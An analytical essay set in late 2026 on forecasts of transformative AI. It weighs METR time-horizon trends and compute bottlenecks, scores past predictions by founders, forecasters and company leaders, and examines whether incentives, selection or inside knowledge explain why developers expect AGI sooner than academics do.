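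In November METR added tasks that depend more on judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit the gap Kapoor and his co-authors see between checkable and open-ended work. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

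The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) is a better check on ordinary work. It consists of real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture, video and data analysis. People judge whether an AI agent's result is at least as good as the one a professional delivered. In October 2025 the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 met it on 41.3%, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

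This is hard to explain if AI is improving only at code and mathematics. An architectural model or an animated advert has no automatic test of success, and half the projects took the professional more than 11 hours. Progress has also been uneven. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both from September, score only about 21%, so one new model accounts for about half of the rise. If success follows an S-shaped curve through the two best scores, AI will reach 90% in about ten months, or September 2027. But two scores are very little evidence for a curve, and the last projects may be the hardest.

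The index also leaves out much of what makes a job difficult. Its freelance projects come with a written brief, and none require teamwork or conversations with the client. An employee has to find out what the client really wants, and may have to persuade a colleague to help.

Records from inside AI companies suggest much shorter time horizons than METR's trend does. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections of METR's horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizon was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed in real work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

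A constant gap of 33 times would delay the dates by only about five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace. But Naam found that the gap was growing, which is more serious, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than the projections did. If that continues, adding a fixed delay to the dates won't correct them.

Part of the gap comes from how each side counts hours. METR times people who have never seen the project, and it admits that they probably take longer than a professional who knows the work. An engineer might need one hour to fix a fault in familiar code that would take a contractor five. Real tasks that staff estimate at one hour can therefore be as hard as test tasks that take several. This could explain a several-fold gap, but probably not a 33-fold one, and it would explain a growing gap only if knowing the project mattered more for longer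 tasks.

### The shortage of long tasks

METR has little direct evidence about how long people take to complete the longest tasks. The January version of the test had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the other 26. Timing more people would be slow and expensive. Two attempts at each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of skilled work, and some attempts would fail.

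With so few long tasks, the results for the best models are very uncertain. METR estimated in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) warned against taking the number literally. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, a difference of 13 months of progress at the current pace. That is longer than the projected wait for month-long tasks. The newer tasks help with this, but METR still has to estimate how long people would need for many of the longest ones.

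Tasks can also take people a long time for different reasons. One 100-hour task might be routine work throughout, while another depends on a single difficult idea that most people take two weeks to find. AI may do the first easily and fail the second every time. METR's curve puts both at the same point, so a growing horizon doesn't show which kind of difficulty AI has learned to handle.

### Computing power and experiments

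The forecasts for 2027 also assume that nothing else will hold research back. Kwa, another METR researcher, points out that faster coding can raise output only up to a limit if the rest of the job is a strict bottleneck. Computing power is the most likely bottleneck, because researchers have to test their ideas and AI can't make a company's chips run more experiments than they have capacity for.

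Suppose a company can run 1,000 useful experiments a month, but its researchers think of only 300. AI that triples the number of ideas will also triple the number of experiments, to 900. If AI triples the number of ideas again, to 2,700, the company can still run only 1,000 experiments. After that, AI can help only by choosing better ideas or reducing the resources each experiment needs. The company could therefore progress very quickly one year and much more slowly the next.

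Davidson thinks the past year has ruled out the strongest form of this objection. Some economists had argued that extra research work would achieve almost nothing without faster growth in computing power, but Anthropic doubled its pace without that growth. A bottleneck could still appear later. Some methods may also show their benefits only in very large models, so researchers can't find them through many small experiments.

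*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion. Outsiders need that analysis more than any other part of the evidence, because people who agree that progress has doubled can still disagree about whether it will double again.

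### From AI research to the rest of the economy

A superhuman AI researcher would not by itself be transformative AI. The AI Futures Project expects it to produce systems that can do all other desk work soon afterwards, but that forecast depends on a strong feedback loop. If the loop is weak, AI's abilities in other kinds of work will have to improve at their own pace.

METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but from very different starting points, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. In a field where the horizon is 100 times shorter than in software, AI lags by 6.6 doublings, which is about two years if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and about four years if it doubles every seven. If the horizon is 10,000 times shorter, the lag is about four years at the faster rate and eight at the slower one.

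On these figures, even the slowest fields would reach today's software level by the mid-2030s if they improved as quickly as software. Progress may be slower in robotics or drug development, where it takes far longer to find out whether an idea worked. If the horizon in such a field doubled only once every two years, a 100-fold gap would take about 13 years to close.

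## How earlier forecasts have turned out

Many older forecasts can now be checked because their deadlines have passed. The founders of AI expected human-level machines decades too early. Since about 2021, most forecasters have expected advances later than they came, including forecasters with the best records in other subjects. Company leaders have usually predicted advances too early, but often not by much.

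### The founders and their critics

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, made the field's best-known failed prediction when he wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". The line is usually dated to 1965, as in RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020), but Muehlhauser traced it to 1960 in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016). The deadline was therefore 1985 or 1980, and Simon was wrong by more than 40 years in either case.

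Simon's prediction is a little less extreme in context. He went on to say that people would keep an economic advantage in jobs that involve rough physical surroundings, some unfamiliar kinds of problem, or dealing with others face to face. So he expected machines to be able to do every job by the deadline, but not to take them all. His chess forecast is easier to score. In 1957 he said a computer would be world champion within ten years, but it took 40.

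Other researchers were less confident than popular histories suggest. A much-quoted 1970 article in *Life* magazine reported that Marvin Minsky, another founder, had promised a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years and 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years. The largest group, 42%, correctly thought they would take more than 50 years.

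Some sceptics of the period also made good forecasts. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future" and that first-rate translation would take significant innovation. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, however, wrote in 1965 that no program could play even amateur chess. That was true at the time, but a program beat him two years later.

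The best early forecast came from a trend line. In the 1995 edition of their textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line, which reached the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in 1997. A computer beat him that year (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020, *Forecasting AI Progress*). Russell and Norvig had a single agreed measure of skill, 30 years of data and a target only two years away, and nobody forecasting AGI has all three.

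### Always twenty years away

The fullest study of old predictions is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). Of the 257 predictions in their database, all made since 1950, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and they reduced each of those to a single year. About a third of the predictions they attributed to experts (21 of 62) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, as did 13 of the 33 they attributed to non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than non-experts at predicting when AI would arrive, and that both groups tended to put it about 20 years away.

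Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that they apparently mistook a spreadsheet column showing how each person had arrived at a date, for example by intuition or with a model, for one showing who was an expert. As a result, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction.

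Armstrong then sorted the same predictions by profession.

| Who made the prediction | Share placing AI 10–25 years ahead | Share placing it more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

Long before today's AI companies existed, people trying to build general AI expected it sooner than the rest of the field did. But each group is small, and AI Impacts never finished classifying everyone by expertise.

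Forecasters' habit of choosing a date about 20 years ahead is still present after the correction, at least in weaker form. A date that far ahead is close enough to make the work seem important, but few people will remember the forecast when the date arrives. Company leaders who now say two or three years are not following this habit, and their forecasts will be easy to check.

### The first modern tests

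In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley began a more careful kind of test by paying professional forecasters to predict AI's scores on two benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. These were MATH (problems from mathematics competitions) and MMLU (exam questions from many subjects). AI did far better than the forecasters expected, and they underestimated it again in a second contest for 2023. According to Sarma and colleagues, the superforecasters underestimated AI the most, while Steinhardt himself and the Metaculus forecasters did best. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) instead reports that experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did.

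The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease, and tried to persuade one another. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions whose answers were known by 2025. Four of them were about AI's performance on tests, and the table shows the probability each group gave the actual outcome.

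| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If four events were each given a 25% chance and all four happened, the forecasts were probably too low, although one such event happening would not by itself show that a forecaster had made a mistake.

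The experts did better than the superforecasters on every question, having given the outcome between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability. If the four results were independent, these ratios could be multiplied:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI by 65 to one. But all four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so together they are only slightly stronger evidence than one result, and the ratio is closer to three or four to one.

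Climate experts overestimated progress in their field, whereas AI experts had underestimated it in theirs. The climate experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to be capturing 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Across all the questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The AI experts may have understood their subject better than the superforecasters did, or they may have had the usual optimism of specialists in a field where it turned out to be right.

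Individual forecasters of both kinds were also less accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about slow trends or unlikely events that did not happen.

### Forecasts for 2025

A very different group forecast AI progress more accurately. At the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of the year, and 421 took part. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, so they were far more optimistic about AI's abilities than most experts. Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts with the results.

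| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
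| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

(Where the table gives two starting scores, OpenAI's o3 model raised the record just as the survey began.)

These forecasters were close on three of the five benchmarks but still underestimated results on Cybench and OSWorld. Their largest error was on revenue. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but that explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion, whereas actual revenue grew almost fivefold.

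Within the survey, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later, and if anything slightly less, so an early timeline does not appear to be a sign of understanding AI better. For years, the timelines of Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil differed by decades, largely because the two disagreed about what benchmark scores meant. A forecaster can predict next year's scores perfectly and still be wrong about when AI will be able to do most jobs.

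### The LEAP panel's early results

The experts on the LEAP panel have repeated some of the tournament's mistakes. In late 2025 they forecast scores on a set of difficult programming problems called LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard). The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% by the end of 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33% soon after the survey closed on December 20, about five years earlier than the median expert had forecast.

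The jump was less dramatic than it looks in percentages. GPT-5.2 solved five of the 15 problems. A reader pointed out that the previous best models had solved only one each but three between them, so the new model added two to the total AI could solve. Each problem moves the score by almost seven points, which makes the result a weaker measure of AI's progress, although forecasters knew they were predicting a score.

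The panel's spring 2026 forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon became outdated even faster. Panellists expected it to reach three to three and a half hours by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Three days before the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the progress that panellists expected by the end of the year had already happened.

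In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that forecasters had also underestimated AI companies' revenue and the use of AI at work. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%.

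Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he has some interest in showing that AI has progressed faster than expected. But when he scored his own forecasts for LEAP, he found two clear misses, and in both he had expected progress to be much slower than it was.

### Mathematics

FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, is the clearest example of how quickly expectations became outdated. It consists of math problems whose answers a computer can check. When it came out in November 2024, the best model solved 2% of the problems.

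| Forecast | When made | Score reached |
|---|---|---|
| 40% by the end of 2025 (AI Digest survey median) | Start of 2025 | 40.7% at the end of 2025 |
| 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | August 2025 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| 97% in 2030 (Todd) | August 2025 | 94% by September 2026 |

Todd's 32% was higher than most LEAP forecasts, so the typical panellist was even further from the actual result. However, progress was not fast enough for Metaculus' question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* to resolve yes. Anyone who had predicted yes was less than nine months too early.

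One reason for the errors is that people tend to think in percentage points. Todd says he failed to appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% can be as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Scores on a benchmark often follow an S-shaped curve, on which the odds of solving a problem (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) grow by a constant factor. FrontierMath went from 2% to 40% in about a year, so the odds rose from 0.02 to 0.67, or roughly 33-fold. After nine more months at that rate they would be

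0.67 × 33^0.75 ≈ 9.2

which is a score of 90%, close to the actual 94%. Adding percentage points at the 2025 rate would have given only 69%.

But the calculation works so well partly because of its starting point. OpenAI's o3 had already reached 24% by the end of 2024. Measured from there, growth during 2025 looks much slower, and the same method predicts only 54% for September 2026. Forecasters in 2025 had to decide whether the leap to 24% was the start of a faster trend or an exception. Todd often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the faster one, but the faster one continued.

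The largest error in the record concerns open problems. In the ESPAI survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve an unsolved problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. Todd had given such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a bigger gap between AI's performance on hard problems with known answers and on those that need a new idea.

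That date also fits poorly with researchers' other forecasts. In the 2023 survey, they gave machines an even chance of doing every task better than human workers by 2047, seven years before their colleagues expected AI to solve a problem of this kind. The two forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, since almost no human worker solves such problems either, but both are hard to reconcile with a careful picture of how AI would develop. An earlier sign that researchers' forecasts could be unreliable came in 2022, when they predicted that AI was years away from writing a high school history essay. A few months later, ChatGPT started writing them for millions of students.

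### Claims by company leaders and sceptics

Company leaders and their critics rarely enter forecasting tournaments, so their public claims have to be scored one at a time.

| Claim | Deadline | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, March 2024: AI will probably be smarter than any single human "next year" | End of 2025 | Missed, and still not true on any ordinary reading |
| Altman, January 2025: the first AI agents may "join the workforce" and materially change companies' output | End of 2025 | Partly true for programming by the deadline; wider effects came later or not yet |
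| Amodei, March 2025: AI will be writing 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Missed for the industry; about right for Anthropic |
| Marcus, January 2025: no AGI in 2025, and agents will stay unreliable outside narrow uses | End of 2025 | Right about AGI, mostly right about agents |
| Marcus, July 2025: a forecast of AI's coming success in mathematics is "pure fantasy" | None | Wrong within 14 months |
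| Russell, December 2025: language models may have reached a plateau | None | Wrong within a year for the systems built on them |

The website AI Forecast Ledger scores prominent predictions. Its *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts the claims by Musk, Altman and Amodei as simple misses. That is fair in Musk's case, although he said "probably".

Amodei's prediction was about code in general, and it failed. In October 2025 he said that AI was already writing 90% of the code at Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. But at Google, one of the leaders in AI, the share was about half around the end of that year, and most companies were well behind Google. Still, the prediction correctly described where the most advanced users were going. Nobody counts all the world's code, so it is impossible to say whether the broader claim has come true yet, or when it did.

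Altman's claim is harder to call wrong, because he said only that agents "may" join the workforce. Tens of thousands of programmers found them useful by around the end of 2025, so the first half of the claim came true if a programmer's assistant counts as a member of the workforce. The second half, a material change in what companies produce, came true at most eight months late in OpenAI's research organization, where agents were doing three times as much work as people by mid-August 2026. It is still unresolved for most of the economy.

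On mathematics, Marcus went wrong by treating an ability as out of reach. He was criticising Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, whom Todd names as one of the few people to predict what happened. Marcus's forecasts for 2025 were much better, because there he was predicting that products would disappoint over 12 months. He said there would be no AGI that year when Musk was saying there would be, and he predicted what most companies would get from agents more accurately than Altman did.

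In Todd's overall ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that when a leader said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months, or one to three times as long as forecast. Applied to Hassabis's October 2026 estimate of two to three years, the rule puts AGI between late 2028 and late 2035. But a rule drawn from forecasts of a few months may not hold over several years, and Musk's longer forecasts have slipped by more.

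The *AI 2027* scenario has a similar record. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that the quantities they had predicted were changing at about 65% of the expected pace. A preliminary update in July raised this to 75%, and Todd estimates 70–90%. But the scenario underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

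### Problems with keeping score

Which predictions are counted can determine how accurate forecasters appear. AI Forecast Ledger logs what it calls the "loudest" predictions and had collected 11 by September 2026. Five had been settled, and one of those had come true, a score of 20%. Loud predictions are often extreme, so this score is weak evidence of how reliable company leaders usually are.

The Ledger also shows how a scorer can change the claim being scored. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, and that hospitals should stop training them. The Ledger marks this wrong because the number of American radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That increase is a good reason to reject Hinton's advice, but his claim about ability needs a different test, because a hospital could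 employ more radiologists even if AI read scans better than they did.

The Ledger overstates the one forecast it counts as a success. It credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with predicting, in a bet with the researcher Paul Christiano, that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky deserves credit for being closer than Christiano, but he had only said that the chance was at least 16%, about twice Christiano's figure.

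Checking forecasts before their deadline creates another bias. If AI passes a forecast for the end of 2026 in July, the forecast is already known to be too low, but nobody can be sure that a forecast is too high until the year is over. An October count of wrong forecasts will therefore include some that were too low but miss those that were too high. Todd's own prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may yet prove too high.

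All the recent tests also cover the same period, from 2021 to 2026, when AI improved unusually quickly. Anyone who expected fast progress would look skilled in those years, just as anyone who expected slow progress would have in the 1970s. Ten questions about benchmarks in that period are therefore closer to one independent observation than to ten.

### From test scores to the economy

The forecasters who were wrong about mathematics have so far been right about the economy. Todd notes that most of them expected no large effect on growth or employment by now, and there has been none. Epoch AI quotes Patel's remark that models are becoming more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect transformative AI soon, but more useful at the rate predicted by people who expect it later.

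Revenue is the best evidence against that remark, because customers presumably pay for AI only if they find it useful. Even the optimists in the AI Digest survey expected half the revenue that the companies earned. But the $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached by July 2026 equals about 0.3% of American output, far from a change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

Test scores are a limited guide even to AI research, because the problems in RE-Bench are as self-contained as METR's other tasks. So the record of earlier forecasts is a good reason to raise a cautious panel's forecasts of next year's benchmark scores, but it gives much less guidance on how far to move a date for AGI.

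The 2022 tournament was partly meant to test whether people who forecast accurately in the short run hold particular views about the long run. The correlations between short-run accuracy and forecasts of long-term risks were all close to zero. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

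## Whether incentives, selection or inside knowledge explain the gap

Developers expect transformative AI much sooner than most academic researchers do, although both groups can read the same papers and test the same public models. The groups differ in what they gain from a forecast, who joins them and what they see before it is public. They also often mean different things by AGI. Several of these differences could contribute to the gap at once, though critics of either group tend to treat one as the whole explanation.

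### Commercial interest

A company that expects AGI within a few years can ask investors for far more money than one that expects to sell useful office software. Predicting an early date also attracts engineers who want to work on something historic, and it justifies building data centers that current revenue could not pay for. If these incentives explain developers' forecasts, company leaders should be most optimistic when raising money, and people whose businesses AGI would damage should be sceptical.

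Anthropic's valuation and spending commitments make sense only if AI becomes much more useful soon. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that it had completed its initial public offering, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. The price was above the range of $70 to $78 that the company had given three days earlier, and it valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*. That is about 22 times a year's revenue at the third quarter's rate. The $895.4 billion that the company has committed to spend, mostly on computing and infrastructure, equals 13 years of revenue at the same rate, based on figures from Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

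In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or getting AI to improve AI. He adds that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Its share price therefore depends on the same claim that underlies its leaders' early forecasts.

Salesmanship alone, however, doesn't explain the timing of Amodei's forecasts. In early 2025 he and his company expected powerful AI in 2026 or 2027. By February 2026 he gave only about even odds that it would arrive between 2027 and 2029. He moved his date back three months before Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors and nine months before it sold shares to the public, when an earlier date would have been most valuable.

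Commercial interest can also make people sceptical. Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, called the excitement about AGI "hypnosis", according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. Salesforce sells subscriptions to office software, which capable AI agents might replace, so his scepticism suits his company as much as the opposite view suits Anthropic.

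### What declaring AGI was worth to OpenAI

For several years OpenAI had a direct contractual interest in the arrival of AGI. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI planned to license it only "pre-AGI technologies". If AGI arrived, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the changes in these terms.

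The definition in OpenAI's charter was too vague for a contract worth billions. The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed on a financial test, under which AGI would exist when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, or about $100 billion. A system could pass that test by being very good at a few things that customers pay for. In October 2025 the companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

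These terms gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to resist, but the current agreement removes both reasons. Microsoft (2026) announced in April that OpenAI will keep paying it a share of revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI published the same terms, and Willison takes the quoted phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies.

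Five months later Greg Brockman said that he thought AGI had arrived. He can't have been trying to end Microsoft's rights, because his remark no longer affected them. But it was also much less risky for OpenAI than a formal declaration would have been in early 2026, when the expert panel could have publicly rejected it. He made the remark at the launch of a new model, when it was useful as advertising and had no legal consequences.

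### Leaders who cannot stop alone

Stuart Russell thinks commercial pressure affects what company leaders do more than what they believe. In New Delhi in February 2026, he said, "Each of the CEOs of the main AI companies, I believe, wants to disarm" (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). But he thinks none of them can do so "unilaterally", because competitors would overtake the company and investors would immediately remove its leader.

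On this account, a leader can sincerely expect dangerous AI by 2028 and still race to build it. Such a leader would refuse to slow down alone but ask for rules that bind every company. Anthropic has done roughly this. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a promise that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators whatever its rivals do, but will slow development only if the whole industry does.

Russell's point about investors fits Anthropic less well. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters and is held by a company the seven co-founders control. A trust whose members are supposed to have no financial stake can choose a majority of the board. Ordinary shareholders therefore can't vote Dario Amodei out. But they can sell their shares, which would make it harder for Anthropic to raise the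 money it has promised to spend. The voting structure also doesn't protect Anthropic from competitors.

### Whether companies spend as if they believe their dates

A company's spending is a better guide to its leader's beliefs than an interview, because the company loses money if it spends on a wrong forecast. In February 2026, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* discussed whether Anthropic was buying too little computing power for its stated timelines. A company sure it would have a "country of geniuses" within two years would want many chips to run it on.

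Anthropic's third-quarter accounts suggest that it had bought too little computing power. The company blamed its operating loss mainly on capacity rented under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year deals. It would have needed less short-term capacity if it had ordered more earlier. Its purchases therefore appear to have been more cautious than its leader's forecasts.

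A company that sincerely expects AGI soon would still be careful about how much computing power it buys. Suppose it sees an even chance of $400 billion in revenue in 2028, and otherwise expects $100 billion. If it orders $300 billion of computing power for that year, it has a 50% chance of a $200 billion shortfall, so it would probably order much less. Anthropic's present commitments are closer to what Amodei's dates imply, and it would be strange to sign them just for appearances. But they are weaker evidence of his sincerity than they seem, because new shareholders would bear much of the loss if he were wrong.

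### Academic interest

Professors also have an interest in believing that scaling won't be enough. Many have spent decades on methods that would matter much less if it were. University groups also can't afford to train the largest models, so they can contribute more if AI still needs new ideas.

Academic life also rewards caution about dates, since a researcher who chooses a late one is less likely to be embarrassed. People still quote Herbert Simon's overly early forecast more than 60 years later. Surveyed researchers gave a date for solving something like a Millennium Prize problem that was 28 years too late, but they answered anonymously, so the error won't be linked to their names.

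If loyalty to a method explains academic scepticism, sceptics should think AI lacks what they themselves study. The best-known critics fit this pattern. Yann LeCun works on world models, Richard Sutton on learning from experience and Gary Marcus on combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning, and each thinks his own subject is what AI is missing. LeCun and Sutton have also founded companies to develop their approaches, so their criticism of language models now helps to sell a competing product.

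The same explanation predicts that people whose methods won will be the least sceptical. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the early work on neural networks, fit this well. Gizmodo lists both among the signatories of an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until certain conditions are met. But LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with them for the same work, draws the opposite conclusion. The economists on the LEAP panel, most of them professors, also made much the same forecasts as the computer scientists. This counts against the explanation because economists have neither neural networks nor a rival method to defend.

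Russell's date arguably runs against his interest, because governments and donors would presumably give his research center more money if they thought AGI was five years away. But he also wants developers to redesign AI from the start, which is practical only if there is time to do it. A critic can find a motive for almost any forecast, so motives alone are not a good basis for judging one.

Caution is probably the most important of these academic incentives, because it affects even people who have no rival method to promote. It could explain why researchers were slow to move their dates earlier. It is less likely to explain a gap of decades in anonymous surveys, where a bold answer doesn't put the respondent's reputation at risk.

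### Selection

People who expect AGI soon have a strong reason to work for a company building it, whether to get rich, share in the discovery or make it safer. Those who consider AGI a fantasy have less reason to apply, so these companies would be full of people who forecast early dates even if nobody exaggerated or learned anything new at work.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 300 of 1,000 new AI graduates expect AGI within ten years and 700 do not. One in five of the first group joins an AI company, compared with one in twenty of the second:

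300 × 0.20 = 60 who expect AGI soon

700 × 0.05 = 35 who do not

So 63% of the graduates the companies recruited expect AGI within ten years, compared with 27% of those who went elsewhere, even though all 1,000 had the same education and the same evidence.

The best historical evidence is a set of old predictions in which AGI researchers expected human-level AI sooner than other AI researchers did. AI Impacts found that the most optimistic members of each group differed by only about five years, but the least optimistic differed by about 60 years or more. People who publish predictions are not typical of their profession, but most of these predictions were made before today's AI companies existed, so owning shares in those companies or having access to their secret models cannot have caused the difference.

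Individual careers show the same order of events. Shane Legg says that since 2009, the year before he helped found DeepMind, he has given AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, so his forecast can't be a product of working there.

Selection is especially strong at Anthropic. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. People who choose an employer for its safety policy presumably already think that AI will become powerful enough to need one. The early dates in Anthropic's internal poll may therefore be unusual even among developers.

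Selection can't fully explain the gap, because employees keep being surprised by AI's progress. Matthew Rahtz, an engineer at Google, had spent three years testing what AI could do, and in July 2026 he still called the recent pace of progress "a shock". Stephanie Chan, a scientist at the same company, wrote that AI had surprised her repeatedly, no matter how often she revised her predictions. If employees had joined already expecting transformative AI soon and kept the same forecasts, fast progress would not surprise them, so their forecasts evidently changed after they joined.

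Selection doesn't show who is right either. The people who joined OpenAI in 2016 because they expected rapid progress were unrepresentative, but they predicted the next ten years better than most of their colleagues who stayed in universities.

### Inside knowledge

Developers use their best models for months before customers can, and they know how much those models help with their own research. Outsiders usually have to wait until a company chooses to publish this information. In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code recently added to the company's software. Its engineers were also producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, according to Fortune (2026). The same month, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI now produced most of the leading developers' code, though it could hardly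 program four years before.

Staff who watched AI help build its successors had good reason to expect faster progress, and outsiders could not have known the internal figures. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of this help. Two months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI had probably caused most of the increase. The estimate gave outside support to an insider's claim, although Anthropic withheld much of the supporting evidence from the public.

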